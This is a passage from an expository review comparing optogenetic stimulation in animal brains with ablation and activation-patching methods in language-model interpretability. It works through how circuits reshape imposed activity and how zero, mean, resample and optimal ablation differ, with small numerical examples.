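Most optogenetic experiments deliver a brief impulse rather than playing back recorded activity. DeAngelis, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2020) describe this limitation of their own work in *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila*. They projected spots of light onto walking flies for 10 or 30 milliseconds to activate sensory neurons on particular legs. When the light activated touch-sensitive neurons, the flies slowed and turned away, a sensible response to an unpleasant touch. But their legs did not move quite as they do in spontaneous turns, when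 mainly the front legs move further apart. Stimulation also changed the spacing of the middle and hind legs.

DeAngelis and colleagues say natural patterns are hard to impose because researchers have to record all the relevant activity during natural behaviour and then deliver a different pattern to each of many kinds of cells. Some experiments have overcome part of this difficulty. Bounds and colleagues approximately reproduced recorded firing rates in a few dozen cells, but did not test the effect on behaviour. Rebello and colleagues replayed an odour response with some of its original timing, but used spots of light that each covered many cells.

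Better control of timing would let experimenters edit a recording as well as replay it. Mardinly and colleagues (2018) propose deleting spikes from chosen cells and changing the timing of spikes. A 2026 conference abstract, *Complex Temporal Activity Patterns Replayed with Fast 3D Acousto-Optical Stimulation*, describes a method for controlling individual cells in three dimensions with patterns that change over time. The method is intended to partially restore vision.

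None of these experiments achieved single-trial playback. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) considers an extreme version of it as a thought experiment. A person sees a green light and presses a button while researchers record the voltage of every neuron in the person's brain. They then play the recording back into the same neurons. This is not feasible in people, so the paper simulates it with a simple artificial brain. In artificial neural networks, researchers can already copy activations exactly from a run on one input into a run on another, a method called activation patching.

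Perfectly replaying the whole-brain activity recorded while a person pressed a button would not identify the neural code, even if the person pressed the button again. The replay would reproduce every feature of the original activity, and any of them could have caused the press.

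## Does the network keep the pattern it is given?

Stimulated cells excite and inhibit other cells, some of which feed back onto them, so the resulting pattern of activity can differ from the one the experimenter imposed. If behaviour changes, the cause may be the stimulated cells, the cells they excited or the cells they inhibited.

### A circuit of two neurons

In a simple model, each neuron's firing rate settles at the sum of its input from outside the circuit, including any light, and its input from the other neurons. Let r be the list of firing rates, u the list of outside inputs and W the table of connection strengths, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Then r = Wr + u, which gives

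r = (I − W)⁻¹u

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of rates unchanged. The same formula converts a change in input into a change in rates.

Suppose two neurons excite each other with a strength of 0.5, so 10 extra spikes per second in one add 5 to the other. An experimenter's light adds 6 spikes per second to neuron 1 and nothing to neuron 2. Neuron 1 then adds 3 to neuron 2, which adds 1.5 back to neuron 1, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. Neuron 1 settles at 8 spikes per second above its baseline, and neuron 2 settles at 4 above its own.

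If the neurons inhibit each other with the same strength, the changes are 8 and −4. Neuron 1 responds the same way in both circuits, so recording only the stimulated cell would not show whether its neighbour had become more or less active.

The circuit also amplifies some patterns more than others. The input (6, 0) is the sum of a shared part, (3, 3), and a difference, (3, −3). With mutual excitation of 0.5, the circuit doubles the shared part and shrinks the difference by a third, which gives (6, 6) + (2, −2) = (8, 4). At 0.9, it multiplies the shared part by ten and roughly halves the difference, which gives about (32, 28). Shining the light on neuron 2 instead would give about (28, 32), which is almost the same pattern. Strong connections can therefore pull quite different inputs towards the activity that the circuit tends to produce anyway.

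Inhibitory neurons' activity can even change in the opposite direction to their outside input. Suppose a group of excitatory cells excites itself with a strength of 1.5 and a group of inhibitory cells with a strength of 2. The inhibitory cells inhibit the excitatory group with a strength of 1 and themselves with a strength of 0.5. Reducing the inhibitory cells' outside input by 5 raises the activity of the excitatory cells by 4 and that of the inhibitory cells by 2, because the excitatory cells, now less inhibited, send the inhibitory cells more additional input than the experimenter removed. *Patterned perturbation of inhibition can reveal the dynamical structure of neural processing* reports this effect in large simulated networks. In such a circuit, an experiment that uses light to activate inhibitory neurons and suppress cortex could leave those neurons firing less than before.

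The formula works best for small changes, because firing rates cannot fall below zero and a neuron near its threshold responds more to a given input than one far below it. W therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

### Suppression around the driven cells

Dalgleish and colleagues imaged the cells surrounding a few dozen stimulated neurons in the barrel cortex while mice tried to detect the stimulation. Licking altered the activity of 46% of the neurons, and the mice licked more often when more cells were stimulated. This complicated comparisons between levels of stimulation, so the researchers gave hits and misses equal weight at every level.

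Stimulation excited 4.4% of the untargeted cells and suppressed 3.8%, slightly more than the 4.0% and 3.3% on trials without light. As more targets responded, suppression of the untargeted cells grew but excitation did not. Across all cells, including the targets, there were 1.30 excited cells for every suppressed one, close to the 1.24 on trials without light. The total number of spikes may still have risen, because these ratios are based on numbers of cells and each activated target fired about ten spikes.

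The suppression did not cancel the signal the mice used. In data not used to fit the model, the number of activated targets explained 66% of the variation in lick rates, suppression of the surrounding cells explained about 1%, and excitation of those cells explained none. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that the targets' spikes may reach other areas before local inhibition can stop them.

They had chosen their targets without regard to tuning. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025) tested whether tuning determines which cells lose activity. They played mice tones of 16 and 54 kilohertz and stimulated five cells that responded strongly to one of the two. About 72% of the targeted cells then responded more than before.

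Cells in the auditory cortex respond less to a tone as it repeats, which could be mistaken for suppression, so the experimenters ran control sessions using the same procedure with the laser power set to zero. Compared with these controls, untargeted cells that preferred the same tone as the targets responded less to that tone. Cells that preferred the other tone showed no such change. The effect was largest in the most selective cells and occurred throughout the imaged area, about half a millimetre across.

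Total activity among the sound-responsive cells did not differ detectably between stimulation and control sessions, but the stimulation had shifted activity from some cells to others with the same preference. If the experimenters had measured only the total, they might have concluded that the stimulation had no effect.

Responses were still reduced in a later session without stimulation. The linear model with fixed connections does not predict this, because its rates return to baseline when the extra input ends. The persistence suggests that stimulation changed the circuit for at least some minutes, so later trials may have tested a different circuit from the first ones. Kang and colleagues also argue that the rebalancing was immediate, because responses were already lower on the first trial. This evidence is weaker, because responses in the control sessions were also lower from the first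 trial.

### Can one neuron excite its whole neighbourhood?

In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) found widespread excitation instead. They stimulated single excitatory cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of six awake, resting mice for 100 milliseconds at a time. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other imaged cells fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. The stimulated cell usually fired between one and seven spikes in this time, which is within its spontaneous range.

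Only 5% to 8% of nearby excitatory cells connect directly to one another, so much of the excitation must have travelled through intermediate cells. The network changed the pattern from one active cell to many, but briefly preserved information about which cell had been stimulated. When the experimenters stimulated up to ten different cells in turn, a decoder identified the stimulated cell from the activity of the others about 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 25% for guessing.

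Chettih and Harvey (2019) had also stimulated single cells in V1, but according to Kang and colleagues, this suppressed similarly tuned neurons. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* simulated that experiment by adding input to one excitatory cell while the network responded to a stimulus. Similarly tuned cells responded less, which can happen when inhibitory neurons share the tuning of the excitatory cells around them.

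Several differences in method could explain the conflict:

- **Visual input.** Ribeiro and colleagues' mice saw no stimulus. Visual responses in awake mice involve strong inhibition, so an extra spike may recruit more inhibition when the mouse is looking at something.
- **Detecting a decrease.** Ribeiro and colleagues estimated spikes from fluorescence. If a cell fires in only one of every 20 measurement windows, it produces about five spikes in 100 trials. Silencing it removes just those five, while excitation can add many more. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed many suppressed cells, and that analysing the fluorescence directly may reveal suppression more easily.
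- **Choice of neighbours.** Chettih and Harvey's result concerns cells with similar tuning. Ribeiro and colleagues counted responses in all the cells they imaged, so suppression confined to one group could have had little effect on the total.
- **Choice of targets.** Ribeiro and colleagues analysed 54 of the 193 cells they tried to stimulate, after excluding unresponsive targets and experiments. This may have favoured circuits that were easy to excite.

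The lack of a visual stimulus probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* also describes stimulation without visual input, but of small ensembles instead of single cells, and most of the stimulation patterns suppressed the surrounding activity. Compact ensembles with shared tuning mainly caused suppression, while more widely spaced ones amplified the activity of nearby cells. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* tested more than 1,000 ensembles in 15 mice and found that ensemble size also matters.

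These results make it unlikely that a single rule, such as "similar cells excite each other", covers every case. *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2020) reaches a compatible conclusion from simulations in which the influence of one neuron on others depends on how the network is connected. To resolve the conflict between the single-cell experiments, an experimenter could stimulate the same cells with and without a grating on the screen and apply both kinds of analysis to the recordings.

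### Does a tagged memory impose its own pattern?

Jou and colleagues compared two accounts of how stimulating memory-tagged cells in the hippocampus with light makes a mouse avoid a place. The light might replace the network's activity with a new pattern that follows the pulses, or the network might compensate for the added spikes and return to patterns it already produces.

Under anaesthesia, network activity seemed to follow the light pulses. At 10 pulses per second, 45% of recorded cells became more rhythmic at that frequency, although only about 15% were tagged. In awake, head-fixed mice, 67% of tagged cells and 32% of untagged cells fired more during stimulation. When mice ran along a track, tagged and untagged cells responded almost equally.

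In the running mice, pairs of cells that tended to fire together before stimulation also tended to do so during it, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two sets of measurements. The researchers then reduced each second of population activity to a point in three dimensions. The points from periods with and without light overlapped as much as those from two halves of the baseline recording.

The light did change the network, however. Ten-second periods of activity during stimulation resembled those in the baseline less than the baseline periods resembled each other. The path through the three-dimensional space also became less smooth, and its centre shifted along one dimension. Most of these analyses excluded the first minute of stimulation, when any direct effect of the light might have been strongest.

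Another difficulty in interpreting the running experiment is that the experimenters had tagged those mice's cells during runs on the same track. If stimulation reinstated the stored pattern for the track, that pattern would look much like the activity already under way. The recordings therefore don't clearly show whether the network compensated for the light or reinstated the stored pattern.

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in a study that mapped where the mouse brain stores a single fear memory, compared artificial and natural recall across many areas by measuring c-Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after strong activity. They shocked mice in one chamber and tagged active cells in either CA1 or the basolateral amygdala, an area involved in fear. Later, they stimulated the tagged cells in a neutral chamber, which made the mice freeze. An hour after stimulation, they prepared the brains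 and counted the cells containing c-Fos.

For CA1, the comparison covered 15 brain regions. Regions that became more active during stimulation also tended to become more active during natural recall, and the correlation was statistically significant. However, stimulation affected only some of the regions involved in natural recall. A similar comparison of 14 regions for the amygdala also found a significant correlation.

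As a control, the experimenters stimulated randomly labelled cells. This did not cause freezing, but stimulating them in CA1 increased activity in the dentate gyrus, as stimulating the tagged cells had. That increase may therefore have been unrelated to the memory. Activity in four other regions, including the amygdala, increased only when the experimenters stimulated the tagged cells.

Roy and colleagues also used a drug to reactivate tagged cells in several areas at once. Mice froze more when the drug activated cells in both CA1 and the amygdala than when it activated CA1 alone. Adding a part of the thalamus increased freezing further, to about the level of natural recall. Activating more parts of the natural network brought the behaviour closer to normal, but it also increased the total amount of stimulation.

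This is evidence of a partial match at the level of brain regions. A c-Fos count does not show when cells fired, and two patterns that activate entirely different cells in a region could produce equal counts. Jou and colleagues measured individual cells and their timing, but only in one area and not during the behaviour they wanted to explain.

### Playing running speed into the cortex

A July 2026 experiment in mice, reported in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, separated two easily confused questions, whether evoked activity lies on the intrinsic manifold and whether it has the same meaning as natural activity. V1 carries information about running and facial movements as well as images. The researchers asked whether input to V1 or connections within it keep these movement signals on-manifold.

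They recorded about 160 units per session in the deep layers of V1. They estimated the manifold from activity during non-REM sleep, when the mouse was neither moving nor looking at anything. They found the main directions of variation in one part of the sleep recording and measured how much another part varied along each direction. They then shuffled the neurons' identities to find how much variation to expect by chance.

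Directions along which activity varied more than expected by chance were classed as on-manifold, those with less variation than chance as off-manifold, and the rest as "unstructured". Off-manifold activity can still be natural, since natural images evoked activity along both on-manifold and off-manifold directions. Activity related to running and facial movement was concentrated along on-manifold directions.

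The researchers first built a simulated network of 100 units and gave it two inputs. Its responses to both lay mostly on the manifold and occupied overlapping sets of directions. But a decoder trained to read one input from the network's activity could not read the other.

They then ran a similar experiment in mice with an opsin in the excitatory cells of the primary motor cortex (M1) and the primary somatosensory cortex (S1). From each recording, they selected five seconds of the mouse's running speed. While the mouse was awake but not running, they shone light whose brightness followed this speed trace. They alternated between the two areas, with 20 repetitions at each of three intensities.

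The light went to the hemisphere opposite the recorded V1 because M1 and S1 do not project directly to V1 on the other side, so any effect had to travel through other areas. The light preserved the timing of the run but excited cells indiscriminately. It caused no detectable running or facial movement, so actual movement cannot explain the response in V1.

| Test of the activity evoked in V1 | Result |
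|---|---|
| Was it concentrated on-manifold? | Yes, for light in either M1 or S1 |
| Could a decoder trained on real running predict running speed using only the directions that carried the playback? | Yes, better than with random directions |
| Could a decoder trained on the playback predict real running speed? | No |
| Did the playback directions also carry information about facial movement? | Yes, more than random directions did |
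| Did they carry information about which image the mouse saw? | No more than random directions did |

A decoder can give the wrong speed even when activity stays on the manifold. Suppose the manifold is a plane. Real running at speed s moves activity within it by (2s, s), while playback of the same speed moves it by (s, −2s). A decoder trained on playback could recover s by multiplying the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by −0.4, then adding the results. Applied to real running, this gives 0.4s − 0.4s = 0 at every speed.

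The results support the idea that connections within V1 confine activity to certain directions, while the input determines the pattern of activity along those directions. A brain area that reads running speed from V1 might also respond to the playback incorrectly or not at all. The experiment did not test this, because it measured what decoders could read, not how the rest of the brain responded.

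The evidence that the decoders failed is also stronger for S1 than for M1. With S1 playback, the decoder trained on playback predicted running significantly worse than the decoder trained on real running and restricted to the playback directions. With M1 playback, the difference was not significant (p = 0.52), but this comparison used only six sessions. The mouse was at rest during playback, so some of the failure may reflect general differences between resting and running.

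### Comparing evoked and natural activity in flies

A fruit fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord that controls its body. Activating just two or four of them can make the fly walk or groom. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) tested whether these "command-like" neurons act alone.

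Researchers lit the axons of command-like neurons in the fly's neck for five seconds at a time and imaged the axons of other descending neurons. They tested three sets of command-like neurons, which drive forward walking, backward walking and grooming of the antennae. Each set recruited additional descending neurons. Control flies without the opsin in their command-like neurons showed no pronounced response.

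The light might have recruited these other cells only because it made the command-like neurons fire unnaturally fast or steadily. To check, Braun and colleagues recorded the same flies when they walked forwards or backwards on their own, and when a puff of air made them groom.

| Behaviour | How evoked activity compared with natural activity |
|---|---|
| Backward walking | Largely similar |
| Forward walking | Mostly similar, but light strongly activated a small group of cells that were inactive during spontaneous walking |
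| Grooming | Similar overall, with some differences |

The researchers would have missed the extra cells in the forward-walking experiment if they had looked only at the flies' behaviour. These cells were the unnatural part of the evoked pattern, but finding them does not show that they affected the walking.

The researchers then removed the flies' heads to test whether the recruited neurons mattered. The light could still activate the command-like neurons' axons, but those neurons could no longer recruit others in the brain. Headless flies still walked backwards when stimulated, so they could still make coordinated movements. But they no longer walked forwards or groomed, and instead contracted the abdomen or moved the front legs towards the neck.

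A map of the fly's brain connections helped to explain the difference. The neurons for forward walking connect directly to 32 other descending neurons, those for grooming to 23 and those for backward walking to 14. Among nine other sets of descending neurons, those with many such connections drove behaviours that disappeared in headless flies, while those with few or none drove simple movements that remained. Crediting forward walking and grooming to the lit neurons alone would miss other cells that these behaviours require.

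### Measuring the evoked state

Experimenters should therefore measure the activity that stimulation evokes, as well as the light they deliver and the cells they target. The most useful comparison is with natural activity in the same animal, ideally during the behaviour that the stimulation is meant to produce. The comparison should include cells that the light did not target, since the evoked pattern may differ from the natural one there.

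The running-speed experiment shows that a match in overall geometry is not enough to establish that the network kept the pattern. A decoder trained on natural activity, like Shin and colleagues', gives a more specific test, but even a good match applies only to the recorded cells. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that they imaged about 5% of the neurons in the neighbourhood, so they could have missed a large mismatch in the rest.

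If the evoked pattern is wrong, the experimenter can adjust the input. Rearranging the linear formula gives u = (I − W)r, the input needed to produce a desired pattern r. In the first two-neuron circuit, raising neuron 1's activity by 6 while leaving neuron 2's unchanged requires adding 6 to neuron 1's input and subtracting 3 from neuron 2's. Light that can only excite cells cannot do the subtraction. An experimenter with one opsin for excitation and another for inhibition could approach the desired pattern without knowing W, by stimulating, recording the response and correcting the light.

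## What should replace an activation that is removed from an artificial network?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple function, such as changing negative totals to zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Later layers use the activations of earlier ones.

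Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which predict how a text continues. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and blocks of ordinary units called MLPs. Each head outputs a list of activations, which the model adds to a running total that later layers use as input. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next word a score called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities.

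An experimenter can read every activation exactly and overwrite it with any number, but cannot leave it blank, because later calculations need a number there. Removing an activation therefore means choosing a value to replace it, and zero is only one option.

### Four replacements

Let A(x) be the activation of a component A, such as a unit or a head, for the input x. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split it into two parts:

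A(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average activation over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is the difference between that average and the activation for x. The four common replacements treat these parts differently.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the network needs the component's output, including the constant part |
| Mean ablation | μ | Whether the network needs the part that varies with the input |
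| Resample ablation | A(x′) = μ + δ(x′), for a randomly drawn input x′ | Whether a wrong signal from the component changes the output |
| Activation patching | A(x*) = μ + δ(x*), for an input x* chosen to differ from x in one respect | Whether the component carries that particular difference |

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Some call all four methods activation patching, and some use "resample ablation" when they choose the second input deliberately.

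### A network with two units

Suppose units a and b both have an activation of 2 for "low" inputs and 4 for "high" inputs, and the two kinds of input are equally common. The network outputs "high" if a + b exceeds 5.5 and "low" otherwise. An experimenter replaces the activation of a and leaves b unchanged.

| Value given to a | a + b for low inputs | a + b for high inputs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
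| Its natural value | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Its mean, 3 | 5 | 7 | 100% |
| Its value for the opposite class | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Its value for a random input | 4 or 6 | 6 or 8 | 75% |

Mean ablation shows that the network can work without the information in a, since b carries the same information. Zero ablation might suggest otherwise, but it makes every high input fail because it removes the constant part of a from the sum. A brain area can fail in a similar way when it loses a steady drive.

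Mean ablation also hides the influence of a. When a takes its value from an input of the opposite class, the network gets the low inputs wrong, so a wrong signal in a can override a correct one in b. When both units take their values from another input, the network always gives the answer for that input.

Suppose the network also has a third unit, c = max(0, |a − b| − 2.5). For natural inputs a equals b, so c is 0. Mean ablation makes a and b differ by 1, and resampling makes them differ by at most 2, so c stays at 0. Zero ablation makes them differ by 4 for high inputs, which raises c to 1.5. If later layers use c, zero ablation could change the output through a pathway that no natural input activates.

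### Mean ablation and its reference set

One case against zero ablation came from an attempt to find a circuit, the part of a network that performs a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, the missing last word should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. To test whether 26 of its attention heads were enough for the task, the researchers had to disable the others.

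Setting activations to zero (zero ablation) gave noisy results. Wang and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary value, since later parts of the network may rely on an activation's average. They instead replaced activations with their average (mean ablation). If an attention head outputs a name, averaging over sentences with different names removes the particular name but preserves the fact that the head is outputting one.

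The information that a mean activation preserves depends on which inputs are averaged. Every sentence in the original task mentions one name twice, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name had been repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

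Even the proportions of low and high inputs in the reference set can affect the result. In the two-unit network, a set with equal numbers of each gives a mean of 3, and the network answers every input correctly. If 90% of the reference inputs are high, the mean is 3.8. The sum for low inputs is then 5.8, so the same network gets all of them wrong.

Some tasks have no obvious reference set. Park and colleagues studied models that solve mathematical problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. These texts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so the word at a given position in one text has no clear counterpart in another. In a small test, mean-ablating either of two groups of five heads lowered a model's score on a mathematics benchmark from about 60 to about 50. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation distinguished so poorly between the groups,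 but the similar scores could also mean that the groups were about equally important.

### Random draws instead of the mean

Another 2022 method, causal scrubbing, uses resampling to test an explanation of a network. If the explanation implies that an activation does not matter, or that only one feature of it does, then replacing the activation with its value for another suitable input should leave performance unchanged.

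*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relays three objections to mean ablation from the developers of causal scrubbing: the mean can take a model outside its natural range, it can have unpredictable effects on performance, and it removes variation that the model may need. For example, if a pair of activations always lies on a circle, their mean can lie at the centre, where the pair never goes. Resampling avoids this problem for the replaced activations, but their new values may not fit with the activations around them.

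Resampling usually disrupts a network more than mean replacement does, because it supplies a wrong signal instead of none. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated Wang and colleagues' test of their circuit and found that the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour less well when resampled activations, rather than means, replaced those in the rest of the network. The difference was statistically significant when the experimenters replaced the outputs of whole components, but not when they replaced individual connections.

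In the same paper, the circuit scored better when the mean was taken over more sentences. We would expect this, because an average of a few inputs still carries some of their particular signals. With one input, mean ablation is the same as resampling. In the two-unit network, replacing a with one random value gives 75% correct answers. Replacing it with the average of four random values gives about 97%, because a low input then gives a wrong answer only if all four draws are high.

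The weight-sparse researchers still chose mean ablation. They were looking for small circuits in networks whose weights are mostly zero, and found that even part of the causal scrubbing test was much harder to pass. They accept that mean ablation makes their circuits less faithful to the original network, but report that they found much more complete circuits with it than with activation patching.

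### Patching in two directions

Patching changes only what differs between two inputs, which makes it precise but also means it tends to find incomplete circuits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the model's activations on a second prompt, then runs the model on the first prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones.

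The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. "The Louvre is in" helps to locate the components that handle the landmark, and an Italian version of the original prompt helps to locate those that handle the language. Neither will reveal a component that does the same thing for the second prompt as for the original, such as one that detects that the answer should be a place.

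Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Patching can go in either direction:

- **Clean into corrupted (denoising)** tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour.
- **Corrupted into clean (noising)** tests whether the behaviour needs the original activations.

To measure a partial effect, experimenters often use the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect of denoising as

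S = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score S of 0 means patching had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. For noising, 1 − S measures the damage.

In the two-unit network, let the clean input be high and the corrupted one low, and let LD be a + b − 5.5. LD is 2.5 on the clean input and −1.5 on the corrupted one. Patching a in either direction gives a sum of 6 and an LD of 0.5, so S is 0.5. Denoising a changes the answer from "low" to "high", but noising a leaves it at "high", because the clean value of either unit is enough by itself to produce that answer.

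If we raise the threshold from 5.5 to 7.5, the natural answers stay the same, but the network needs both units to answer "high". Noising unit a now changes the answer and denoising it does not, although S is still 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this difference with OR and AND gates. An experimenter who counts only correct answers and patches one unit in one direction can miss a component that matters.

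Real networks have such alternatives. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup made up for about 70% of a component's lost contribution, so the measured effect was less than a third of that contribution.

Denoising can also attribute to one component computation that others performed. An activation late in the network already reflects everything before it, so restoring it may restore the behaviour without restoring the earlier components. A high logit difference needs checking, because a patch that damages the network can raise the difference by lowering the logit of the wrong answer, which looks like a partial recovery.

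Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces a key word or name with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and the other adds strong random noise to the numbers that represent that word or name. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they patched clean activations into five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but word replacement did not. When they varied the number of layers patched at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement.

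Adding noise and replacing words also picked out different heads for Wang and colleagues' name task. With noise, a head that normally helps by detecting a repeated name appeared to make performance worse. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the head. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend replacing words because the model can still process the altered prompt normally.

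Some datasets contain paired texts that can supply replacement activations for each other. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score texts according to human preferences. Each training example contains a preferred and a less preferred answer, so the library can copy activations from one into the other. It recommends zero ablation only when there is no such pair. But the two answers rarely have the same length, so the library copies activations only at positions that both have, and words at the same position may play different roles.

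Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because it tends to keep a network closer to its natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching does not guarantee this.

### Finding the best constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can harm performance. "Deletion" removes information about the input. "Spoofing" inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or respond in a way it never did in training. Only the harm from deletion should count if we want to measure how much the network needs the information.

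In the two-unit network with a threshold of 7.5, replacing a with its mean, 3, gives sums of 5 and 7, so the network gets every high input wrong. Replacing a with 4 gives sums of 6 and 8, and the network gets every input right. Both replacements are constants that carry no information about the input, so lost information cannot explain the failures under mean ablation.

Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least harm:

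a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; A = a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; A = a) is its output when component A always has the value a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson usually start from the mean and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the value in the direction that reduces L.

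No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than a*, the best constant. Zero and the mean are also constants, so by definition they do at least as much harm. Resampling picks constants at random, so its average harm cannot be lower than that of a*. This proof does not cover patching, because the second input shares most of its words with the first and the replacement can still carry useful information.

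Li and Janson compared the methods on Wang and colleagues' name task by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small at a time.

| Replacement | Harm from optimal ablation as a share of harm from this method (median component) | Agreement with patching on which components matter most (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random draw | 17.7% | 0.828 |
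| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Patching from a sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

Li and Janson reasoned that spoofing caused about 89% of the harm from zeroing a typical component and 67% of the harm from mean ablation. Optimal ablation came closest to patching without needing a specially constructed second sentence.

However, optimal ablation measures how well a network could do without a component's information, which may not reflect how the network normally works. With the threshold at 5.5, it would measure no harm from replacing a alone or b alone, even though the network needs one of them. The best constant may also be a value that the component never takes. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because every possible value may give the rest of the network false information.

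### Does the choice matter in current models?

Recent studies often use zero ablation and then check whether mean ablation gives similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) did this in seven families of language models. For each of many grammatical rules, the experimenters found the 1% of units that responded most to it, set their activations to zero and measured how much worse the model became at recognising grammatical sentences. They then repeated the test, replacing the activations with their mean over grammatical sentences.

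In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The units' average activations explain much of this pattern. In the five models with high correlations, the averages were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same number. In GPT-2, the averages were often far from zero.

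Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2, and Li and Janson found that it did much extra harm in the same model, so their results may exaggerate the problem for some newer models. But when two methods insert almost the same number, their agreement does not show that either is reliable.

Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) made a broader comparison in five models of two to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They then removed each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. For mean ablation, they averaged each activation over altered versions of the inputs for the task they were testing, separately at each position in the text.

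For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation were correlated at 0.97. Both types of ablation supported the study's main finding about these circuits, that removing another task's circuit often harms a task about as much as removing its own. With the first method for locating circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation.

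The choice between zero and mean ablation mattered more for circuits made of individual MLP units, where the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 for the two ways of locating circuits. With the first way, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance more than removing another task's circuit did, by 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 points under mean ablation. This may be because the mean preserves whatever is constant across the tested task, such as its format, so removing another task's circuit does less general damage.

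Different replacements also give broadly similar results in smaller comparisons when the effect is large. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads that matter for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B, replacing their activations with either zeros or means. Performance on a set of word problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. On simple arithmetic, it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The differences between the two methods are within the variation between samples of the test questions. Zeroing five random heads lowered performance on the word problems by about 6% and did not lower it on arithmetic, so the large drops were not just a general effect of zeroing heads.

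Zero ablation can be less dependable when an experimenter removes most of a network and tests what remains. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studied heads that help Llama models apply what they have learned in one language to others. It mainly used mean ablation, with averages from the source language, and found zero ablation harsher and more variable. In the three-billion-parameter model, keeping only one comparison set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved about 70% of the original accuracy, while zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by about 6%. The small drop suggests that other heads can replace the set, so the 70% result may not mean that the model relies mainly on those heads. Zeroing the rest may also have removed heads that were interfering with the task.

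Park and colleagues' results show that a large drop in scores can be hard to interpret. They zeroed a few heads from a circuit for answering trivia questions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its scores on three mathematics tests and a science test fell to zero. In a related model with seven billion parameters, zeroing heads from the trivia circuit lowered the score on one of the mathematics tests only from 81.9 to 79.5 and raised scores on two of the others. The smaller model's collapse more likely reflects general damage than lost trivia knowledge. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that a model needs the heads when the alternative is switching them off completely.

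Most of these studies compare zero with the mean. Switching from patching to zero can have larger consequences, as a benchmark for locating circuits shows. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep a proposed circuit intact and patch everything else from a second input. They measure the result with the same kind of normalised score as Zhang and Nanda:

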